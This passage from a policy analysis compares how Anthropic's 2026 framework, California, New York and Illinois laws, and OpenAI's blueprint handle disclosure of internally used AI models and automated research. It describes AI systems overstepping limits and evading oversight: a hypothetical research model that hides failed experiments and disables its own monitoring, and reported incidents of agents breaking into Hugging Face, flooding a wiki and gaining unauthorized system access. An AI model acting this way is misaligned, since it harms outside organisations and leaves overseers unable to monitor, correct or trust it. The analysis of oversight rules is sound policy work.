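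The new rules would apply to a developer that trains models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, and the revenue threshold is five times the figure Anthropic suggested a year earlier. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic thought a test based on capabilities might become necessary as dangerous models get cheaper to train.

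None of these criteria depends on release. In line with California's law, Anthropic also defined catastrophic risk as a risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. This definition covers risks from a company's own use of a model.

Developers would have to test for four categories of risk and publish a summary of the results. The first three are biological weapons, offensive hacking and loss of control. The fourth is automated research and development "in key domains that could accelerate or amplify" the other three. Unlike the 2025 framework, the 2026 framework clearly requires a developer to consider what happens when AI does research. But Anthropic did not specify the key domains, and it treated automation as dangerous only because of its effect on the other risks. A developer whose models were doing most of its research could argue that the work was improving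 products and had little to do with the other three risks. That argument would be hard to defend for research on the models themselves, since faster progress leaves less time to check each new system.

A model would need a system card only if its developer offers it "for general access" and it either is materially more capable than earlier models in some risk category or has materially weaker safeguards. Mythos Preview would not have needed one in April 2026, because Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. The public would have to rely on the risk report for models like this and for models never released outside the company.

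### Six-monthly risk reports

A developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, though Anthropic thought the reports might need to be more frequent if progress accelerated. Each report would describe the relevant abilities of the developer's models, how these had changed since the last report, how they could lead to harm, and the safeguards against each harm. It would then estimate the remaining risk.

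The reports would cover every model the developer serves to outsiders, "as well as any substantially riskier models" it deploys internally. They would also address the risks from internal deployment "as appropriate". Because the reports are due on a calendar schedule, a developer could not avoid them by postponing a release.

Anthropic's standard is that readers of a report should be able to understand most of the reasoning from public information and reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information. A report that only asserted that internal models are safe would not meet this standard. A report that left out how much research those models do would arguably also fall short, if that information would affect the conclusion.

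Redactions could weaken the reports. Anthropic dropped the 2025 exemption for confidential business information but kept the one for trade secrets. It also allowed developers to withhold information that would compromise national security or that they should withhold to comply with the law. Developers could redact only as much as necessary and would have to say what kind of information they removed.

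Anthropic recommended penalties, rising with a company's global revenue, for failing to conduct required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, but did not list failing to publish a risk report. A missing report counts as a violation under the optional scheme in which an agency could seek fines or block further models, so a legislature that rejected the scheme would need to add a penalty for missing reports. False or materially misleading statements in a report would be illegal whether or not the legislature adopted the scheme.

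### What the evaluator sees

Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report and system cards, and would have access to the developer's most capable models, whether public or not. It could also question the developer about its models, its safeguards and the likelihood of a catastrophe, and would be entitled to "reasonable responses".

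The evaluator would then publish a review of the risk report, covering whether the report contained enough information, whether its analysis was rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate, and where the evaluator disagreed with its main claims. The developer could keep the evaluator from disclosing confidential material such as a model's design, cost or size, but generally not from criticizing the report or the company's conduct during the review. METR had much less freedom with its Frontier Risk Report.

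Giving the evaluator access to the most capable models is probably the best protection against a developer leaving an important internal model out of its report. The evaluator could test the model, compare it with the public ones and publicly object to the omission. But testing would not show how many copies the company runs internally or how much of its research they do. The evaluator would have to ask the company, which would have some room to decide which answers were reasonable.

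Anthropic recognized that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggested that the government rate evaluators, perhaps assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, and help fund them so that they did not depend on any one developer. A government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself.

### Which incidents developers would report

Developers would have 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the agency. These incidents would include theft or malicious modification of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that had materialized, and a loss of control that killed or injured someone. The reports would be exempt from public records laws.

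A developer would also have to report a model that used deceptive techniques against it to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrated materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer would judge whether the increase in risk was material. Anthropic excluded deception during tests designed to elicit it. A model that concealed changes to monitoring software while doing ordinary research could require a report on its first day of internal use.

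The attack on Hugging Face shows how much this definition could miss. The exclusion for tests probably would not have applied, because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, not trying to elicit deception. But a break-in at another company is not on the list, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the damage were large enough to count as catastrophic, or if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and materially increased the risk of catastrophe. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The definition Anthropic had proposed the month before might not have required it to report any of them.

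### One research model under both sets of rules

Suppose a large developer publishes a risk report on January 31. The next day its staff start using a new model to write code and run experiments for the model's successor. The new model is stronger than anything the company sells, and the company has no plans to release it. In March, employees discover that the model has been hiding failed experiments and has disabled part of the system that monitors it. They fix the problem and keep using the model. In June the successor replaces it, and the next risk report is due at the end of July.

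Under the 2025 rules, the company would already have published a framework explaining how it guards against models that act autonomously against its intent. If deployment means release, the company would not have to publish anything about the new model in February, March or July. A system card would be due on February 1 if deployment includes internal use, but it would summarize tests and safeguards and would not need to describe the model's job. The 2025 rules have no incident reporting, so the company would not have to report the March incident on either reading.

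Under the 2026 rules, the company would still not have to publish a system card, because it is not offering the model for general access. It would have to tell the agency about the March incident within 15 days of discovering it, but only if it agreed that the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk. The public could first learn about the model from the July risk report, six months after the model began work. The company could argue that this report has to cover only the models it "deploys" and can therefore omit one it has already retired. If the successor is even riskier, the report should cover it, and a good evaluator would probably ask how the company had built it.

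In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic proposed protecting staff and contractors who report activities that pose serious risks to public safety, as well as those who report violations. Ball and Kokotajlo had wanted this broader protection.

### What the developer decides

The 2026 rules depend heavily on the phrase "substantially riskier," but Anthropic did not specify how a developer should judge this. Presumably, the developer would compare an internal model with the models it serves to outsiders. The developer would make the initial decision about whether the internal model is substantially riskier.

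Even an honest developer could find it difficult to decide whether an internal model is riskier than its public ones. A powerful model used by a few hundred vetted employees may pose less risk of biological attack than a weaker model with millions of customers, but much more risk of sabotage, because it can change the company's code and train its successor. The developer should report such a model if it judges each category separately, but could leave it out if it makes one overall judgment. A legislature could settle this by requiring a report on any internal model that is riskier in at least one category.

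The developer would also decide which effects of automated research to discuss. Anthropic did not propose requiring any figures, such as the share of research tasks that AI completes, the computing that AI agents use for research, or how much AI speeds up the company's progress. Without such figures, two companies could publish reports that nobody could compare. If a company reported that AI "assists with" research in both January and July, readers might not notice that AI had taken over most of the work in between.

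In an essay in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but he acknowledged that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). According to Ball, who grades companies on their documentation, Amodei also wrote that recursive self-improvement was already happening across the industry, including at Anthropic.

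### Anthropic's own reports

Anthropic's published risk reports already cover internal models, at least in some cases, as the disclosure of Model 2 in August 2026 showed.

Anthropic's policy is also stricter than the law the company proposed. The policy automatically covers models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research, so the company does not have to decide whether they are substantially riskier. Its 30-day deadline also applies between reports. In the example above, the public could have learned of the research model in March under that deadline, if the company had recognized in February that the model qualified.

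Neither commitment appears in the June framework. Anthropic may have thought they would not suit other companies, or that Congress would not accept them. It may also prefer to keep its most demanding commitments in a policy it can revise, separate from the document it publishes to comply with California's law. Anthropic has shown that at least one developer can report this way, so a legislature could reasonably ask for both commitments.

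### The draft bill of October 2026

Anthropic has called its framework the strongest policy proposal from any frontier developer or policymaker. The claim became harder to defend in October 2026, when Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework.

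In some respects the draft bill was weaker than what Anthropic had suggested in June, which included standards for evaluators, a possible licensing system and shared funding to keep them independent. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected auditors to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

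This matters especially for internal models, because the evaluator may be the only outsider who examines them. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only way to see inside the company.

Critics also objected to the bill's process for stopping a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the bill made him "viscerally angry", and noted that it did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. The bill would also override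 the main state laws on frontier AI. Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had won out over its concern for safety, but he found the bill's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated research useful.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that congressional staff had asked to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wants to become law. He defended the damage thresholds on the grounds that they came from California law, but agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. He argued that courts should guard against abuse of the blocking power, but not with a standard so high that the government could never act. He promised to revise the language on state law, partly to preserve the states' role in setting standards for evaluators.

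Mowshowitz was unconvinced. When a company offers lawmakers a first draft weaker than its stated position, that draft tends to set the terms for what follows. I think he was right to object, even if Anthropic intended to accept improvements.

### The charge of self-interest

On November 18, 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized a much broader attack. *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Stephen Casper, a coauthor of *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Others, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, have their own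 AI companies.

The statement is one paragraph long and does not discuss either framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, the center gave more detail in its announcement, objecting that Anthropic had presented recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy that February, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

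Both proposals would require a developer to follow its own safety framework and describe how it can change that framework, but neither would stop the developer from weakening it. Either would have allowed the February revision, in which Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause.

It is less clear whether the disclosure rules are self-serving. In 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that the Secure Development Framework was similar to its existing policy, so a law would have required little change from it and put more pressure on rivals that disclosed less. But a company may recommend its own practices because it thinks they work, and the thresholds would exempt small competitors while covering Anthropic. The evidence of self-interest is stronger in the draft bill, which treats evaluators leniently and sets a high bar for blocking a model. The June framework's latitude over internal models also benefits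 any company that wants to avoid disclosing them, though Anthropic has so far disclosed more than it proposed to require.

Amodei had anticipated some of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had advocated regulation even when people accused it of hype or of trying to capture regulators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which appeared twelve days after the statement, he argued that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that a leading company can pull others toward safer practices. He conceded that being ahead also accelerates the field.

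Amodei's second essay goes beyond the June framework. He wrote that Anthropic had long advocated risk assessments for "commercially released models". He now proposed that legislation also include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and evaluators embedded in companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei also wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, which Mowshowitz (2026) noted with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

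Anthropic also committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This rule covers internal use, since it applies whether or not Anthropic ever releases the model. The public could not check compliance under the June framework, because developers would not have to disclose when they finish training a model or when staff start using it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the 14-day wait absurdly short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible.

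## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California and New York had already passed transparency laws when Anthropic published its framework in June 2026, and Illinois passed one in July. All three require a developer to publish a report when it offers a model to outsiders. For a model that only its own staff use, the developer must publish its general procedures and send the state a confidential summary of any risk assessment it makes.

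### Which companies SB 53 covers

California's law, SB 53, succeeded SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group, which reported in June 2025, and SB 53 was an attempt to put its recommendations into law. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill much narrower than SB 1047 and described its approach as "very light-touch".

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Apart from incident reporting, the duties that concern internal use apply only to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

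Neither test depends on releasing the model in question, so SB 53 can cover a model that never leaves the company. But a startup with no products, such as Safe Superintelligence, could use a very powerful model for research without ever meeting the $500 million revenue test. The law would not require it to produce a safety framework or report its internal risks. It would have to report serious incidents, but it would not face the law's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test of research spending would be better suited to covering such a company.

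SB 53's computing test has the problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised. The law does not cover a more efficient successor trained with less computing power than the threshold, even if a covered model designed it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

### Reports on models offered to others

In SB 53, "deploy" means to "make a frontier model available to a third party" so that the third party can use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. Giving a third party a model mainly to help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment.

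Anthropic's 2025 proposal left open whether use by a company's own staff counted as deployment. California's law does not count it, regardless of how many employees use the model. A company the size of Google could probably give a model to tens of thousands of employees without deploying it under the law.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must include basic information such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers can meet the requirement with a system card that contains all this information.

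Assuming Claude Mythos Preview was above the computing threshold, its SB 53 transparency report was due when Anthropic offered the model to selected partners, not when staff began using it. SB 53 is stricter on this point than Anthropic's June framework, which would not have required a system card for Mythos Preview. Model 2 needs no transparency report unless Anthropic reverses its decision not to release it.

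### What SB 53 requires on internal use

Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that applies to all their frontier models, released or not. The law lists ten topics, and three of them concern models inside the company:

- how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally"
- how it protects unreleased model weights from tampering or theft, by insiders as well as outsiders
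- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

METR had asked for much of this in January 2025. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so these descriptions have legal force. But the developer writes the framework, and the law does not define "extensively", so a company could decide that a few hundred researchers using a model every day is not extensive use. It can also change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

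In California, information about particular internal models goes only to the state. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they inform the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The legislature reasoned that publishing such documents could threaten public safety. From 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymized information about serious incidents, but the report does not have to include anything from the summaries.

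The split resembles Apollo Research's plan, except that Apollo wanted officials to have a system card by the time staff start using a model. California gets a summary, perhaps months later, and SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the full assessment, inspect the model or object to its use. A developer that made no assessment during the period would have nothing to summarize, although it might be breaking its own framework.

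The summaries also cover only catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Apollo's scenario of a few executives quietly using a model to gain power probably fits none of these categories.

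Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovery, and the reporting form includes a question about whether internal use was involved. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would not have to report a foreign government's theft of an unreleased model under this clause until someone was killed or injured. As under Anthropic's June proposal, an attack like the one on Hugging Face would not clearly require a report.

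Little about internal models is public, so outsiders depend largely on employees to report problems. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report a substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule, but it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher outside that group who noticed a model hiding failed experiments would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

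### What New York and Illinois changed

Legislators in New York and Illinois copied most of California's SB 53, including its definition of "deploy" and its three topics on internal models. The table compares SB 53 with New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
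|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Who receives internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Who can change the quarterly schedule | The developer | The developer, if the office agrees | The developer, if the agency agrees |
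| Express power to share the summaries with other agencies | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's law gives officials the most room to require further disclosure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act lets a new office make rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The office could perhaps require developers to publish information about their internal models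 without new legislation, though a developer might challenge such a rule in court. Large developers will pay the office's costs, which should make it easier to hire people who can understand the companies' reports.

The office can also pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. A state with no AI law might then learn something about the models these companies use internally.

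New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state. A popular product will almost always meet that test, but a model built in California and used only by staff there might not. It presumably would if the developer had a New York office whose staff used it. The law also has no whistleblower section, so employees who want to report concerns about an internal model have to rely on other laws for protection.

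The main addition in Illinois' law is an audit requirement. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide for companies by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Each year a large developer must hire an auditor to check whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes.

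If a company skipped a safety review that it had promised in its framework to complete before staff used a new model widely, California officials might never find out unless an employee reported it. Under SB 315, an auditor who noticed the deviation would have to describe it if it was material, and the company would have to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. The state would also get a redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the full report.

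The auditor would check the company against its own plan, a weakness Ball acknowledged in his June 2026 proposal. The Illinois law does not require the auditor to test any models. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the result. Critics of Anthropic's draft bill feared that auditors would compete to be the least bothersome, and the same could happen in Illinois.

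Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that all three states let developers meet certain obligations by following qualifying federal standards. In California and New York, this option applies to incident reporting, and developers must still submit the internal-use summaries. In Illinois, it applies to the whole Act. A federal law would need equivalent incident reporting and audits to qualify, but SB 315 does not expressly require it to include internal-use summaries, so Illinois could stop receiving them.

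### Automated research in the state laws

None of the three laws requires a developer to disclose how far it has automated AI research, and none mentions AI systems that do such research.

The use of AI for research could still come up in the confidential summaries. If a developer concluded that using AI to do research made a model more likely to escape control, the summary of that assessment should mention it. But a developer that considered its research agents safe could leave out how much work they do. The state could therefore receive much the same summary from a company that uses AI for a tenth of its research and one that uses it for nearly all of it.

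A developer can also put a threshold for automated research in its framework, and would then have to follow its own rules about it. New York's office could use its rule-making power to ask for figures. In Illinois, the auditor could check the commitments a developer makes about automated research in its framework, but would have little to check if the framework doesn't cover the subject.

### The EU's code of practice

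The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI only partly covers models that are not yet on the market. The developer's general safety framework covers a model's use inside the company before then, but a model that never goes on the market may never get the detailed report that Kwon and Casper described. The scope of the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the scope depends on a single definition, and that this uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

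### The first year under SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect. According to Anthropic's announcement, the framework covers hacking, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. The announcement does not mention internal use, although the danger of sabotage arises largely inside the company.

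Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, which it said could go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI later made a similar division. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for reporting on a particularly risky internal model is in the voluntary policy, so if the company missed it, California's attorney general might struggle to penalize the company for breaking its framework. The law defines a framework broadly, so the attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy also counts. A materially false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk would be illegal in either document, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. Even so, a cautious legal department has good reason to put the firmest promises in the voluntary policy, where breaking them is less likely to bring a penalty.

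Anthropic argued that SB 53 prevents companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices. The argument is fair for practices in a company's compliance framework, because the company must publish and justify material changes, though it can still abandon a practice openly.

The confidential part of the law is harder to assess because outsiders cannot request the internal-use summaries. They cannot tell whether California has received careful analyses of unreleased models or a few reassuring paragraphs, so the state's disaster agency would need to be able to judge the summaries' quality.

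Two think tanks with rather different outlooks have defended the basic approach of SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) warn that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to help by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify their claims.

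Singer and colleagues call California's law a critical first step and credit it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. They think California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also write that the state will need to respond to new problems that recursive self-improvement could cause.

SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. California can punish false statements, but it has no auditor like the one in Illinois, and its disaster agency has no stated right to examine an internal model. Several people connected with the report now work for organizations it discusses. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic and Michael Chen joined the California Office of Emergency Services after finishing their work on it, and Ball, who was on its advisory group, is now at OpenAI. The report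 discloses all of these moves, which don't obviously favor one conclusion, since it asks for more than the companies now have to do.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the free-market American Enterprise Institute, also supports mandatory transparency. Bailey calls it the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a good reason not to write particular tests or safeguards into law, but a weaker reason to leave out internal models, because a duty to report what a company's strongest model is doing would not go out of date when the model changed.

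Politics probably explains more about the laws' limits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Leading developers already published safety frameworks and system cards, but they did not usually publish how much of their research AI was doing, and no state required them to.

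On November 18, 2026, Newsom proposed much more ambitious rules, with baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight, emergency power to shut down AI systems and a cap on recursive self-improvement (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). To enforce the cap, California would have to know how much AI contributes to developing its successors, which developers do not currently have to tell the state.

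## OpenAI's and Google's 2026 blueprints for federal law

In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would help the government track progress towards recursive self-improvement. Developers would share measurements of that progress with CAISI, and certified outsiders would examine powerful models that only a developer's own staff use. Google's blueprint, published the same month, does not mention internal use or automated research.

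### A federal law built on state laws

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) has three parts. Congress would turn the state transparency laws into a national one, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". CAISI would become a permanent institution with more money and staff. Agencies across the government would prepare for harm that the rules fail to prevent, for example by investing in defenses against cyberattacks and biological threats.

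In March 2025, OpenAI offered the White House voluntary cooperation in return for protection from liability and relief from some state laws. That August, in a letter to California, OpenAI (2025) still recommended that the state have companies adhere to "global and federal safety ecosystems". By June 2026, it instead wanted binding duties with enforceable consequences and opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability. It still wanted federal law to override state rules on the same risks.

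Developers would have to test for dangers from hacking, weapons, misalignment and loss of control, and for progress towards recursive self-improvement. They would also have to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, hire an auditor every year to check their compliance, secure the weights of unreleased models, and protect employees who report severe risks. The duty to test for progress towards recursive self-improvement goes beyond the state laws, none of which mentions automated research.

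However, OpenAI's list omits the confidential summaries of risk from internal use that California requires large developers to submit. OpenAI called its list a minimum and the state laws a foundation, so Congress could add the summaries. If Congress worked only from the list and overrode the state laws, California officials would stop receiving them.

### Release evaluations and technical assessments

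Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, it would evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It would test a model's abilities and safeguards and could recommend changes, but it could not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation, and if CAISI missed it, the developer could release the model without penalty.

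A model that is never publicly released would not need this evaluation. Anthropic's Model 2 would not have needed one. Claude Mythos Preview might not have needed one either, because offering a model to selected partners is not clearly a public release.

OpenAI recognized part of this problem, writing that evaluations triggered by deployment "may not provide governments with sufficient visibility" into how capabilities change over time. It therefore proposed that developers above certain capability thresholds also undergo periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organizations. The assessments would start with progress towards recursive self-improvement, "highly capable internal deployments", the security of models, and how well companies monitor their models internally.

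CAISI would work with developers, academics and national security agencies to determine how to measure recursive self-improvement. Developers would then give CAISI "appropriate" measurements, and the assessors would check them. CAISI would use the findings to advise policymakers on whether safeguards were keeping pace.

| | When | Does it cover internal models? | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
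| Safety framework and transparency reports | Not specified | Partly, through the account of how the developer tracks recursive self-improvement | The public, with redactions |
| CAISI evaluation | Before public release | Only if the developer plans to release them | CAISI, and the public through the developer |
| Technical assessment | Periodically | Yes | CAISI |
| Compliance audit | Every year | Depends on the rules and the developer's framework | Not specified |
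| Incident report | After an incident | Unclear | Not specified |

The public could therefore read how a developer tracks its progress towards recursive self-improvement without learning how much progress it has made. OpenAI did not propose that CAISI publish even a summary of the assessments. Apollo Research's plan also kept details from the public, partly to avoid intensifying the race between companies. But OpenAI argued elsewhere in the blueprint that a lack of shared measurements and transparency about recursive self-improvement could increase competitive pressure. If so, that is a reason to publish at least some of the figures.

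The value of the assessments would also depend on how often they took place, which OpenAI did not specify. If they were yearly, a company could use a model for research for several months and replace it before an assessor arrived. Assessors could still examine records of the old model if Congress gave them access.

### Incidents involving "deployed models"

The blueprint would require developers to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", a phrase OpenAI did not define. OpenAI's reference to "internal deployments" suggests that a model can count as deployed when only staff use it, and its 2025 Preparedness Framework used the word that way. But OpenAI meant releases when it wrote that CAISI should not block "deployments", and the state laws it wanted Congress to build on define deployment as giving a model to a third party.

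If the phrase means only released models, the federal rule would be weaker than California's, whose reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Under that reading, a developer might not have to report the theft of an unreleased model's weights. If the phrase includes internal use, the rule could still fail to cover models that a company is training or testing. OpenAI's agents were being tested when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, seven weeks after the blueprint came out.

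In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, no other major AI lab had called for changes to the law. Fortune (2026) linked OpenAI's request to the attack on Hugging Face.

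OpenAI soon had another incident to explain. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers found about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. The company promised a framework for reporting such behavior.

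On September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, set out the company's revised position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wanted developers to notify an organization promptly and in writing if a model broke through the organization's security during "development or evaluation" and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. This would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not posts on a wiki that anyone can edit, or a model that sabotaged research inside its own company. The notice would go to the victim, not to the government or the public. Lehane also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, but OpenAI had not yet defined these.

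A developer also has to notice an incident before it can report one, and OpenAI had not known that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Lehane wanted to require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behavior. He said OpenAI was working on a system to monitor its frontier models, "including internal use", and he hoped the system would inform federal rules.

A week later OpenAI published the promised framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can change or abandon it. But it makes the June wording look too narrow, since OpenAI now accepts that outsiders should hear about some misbehavior before release.

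### Khan's criticism of the order of steps

Khan (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary with the same title as the blueprint. Khan argued that the blueprint's duties, though presented as a list, are "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". The assessments need an agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, which nobody has, and qualified assessors, of whom there are very few. Developing both would take years.

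Congress could override the state laws much faster than the government could get the federal system working. Khan's main worry was that Congress would do so first, leaving neither working for some time. Officials would then lose the little they now learn about internal models and have no assessments to replace it.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered Khan directly, but its blueprint includes some of the prerequisites. CAISI's mandatory evaluations would begin only once it had the capacity for them, and Congress would override state laws only with a "comprehensive federal framework in place". However, a framework can be enacted long before anyone can carry it out. Congress could address this by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI has received the first assessments.

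Khan also asked who would decide what the measurements mean. CAISI would formally write the methods, but developers would help design them and supply the data. A company could favor measures that make its own automation look modest, and outsiders would have trouble noticing if the models were internal. Khan suggested publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them, and leaving the final decision to CAISI. She thought that, with only about five frontier developers, government staff might be able to do the assessments themselves, sooner and more independently than private assessors.

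Khan noted a different weakness in the release evaluations. A developer can go ahead with a release if CAISI misses its deadline, so the requirement is weakest when CAISI is busiest. She proposed a limited extension of the deadline instead.

Some of what is missing matters less for disclosure than for safety standards. In September, Lehane reported that OpenAI's research showed AI agents doing some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. CAISI could collect results like these now, even if it could not yet compare them across companies or decide how much automation is dangerous.

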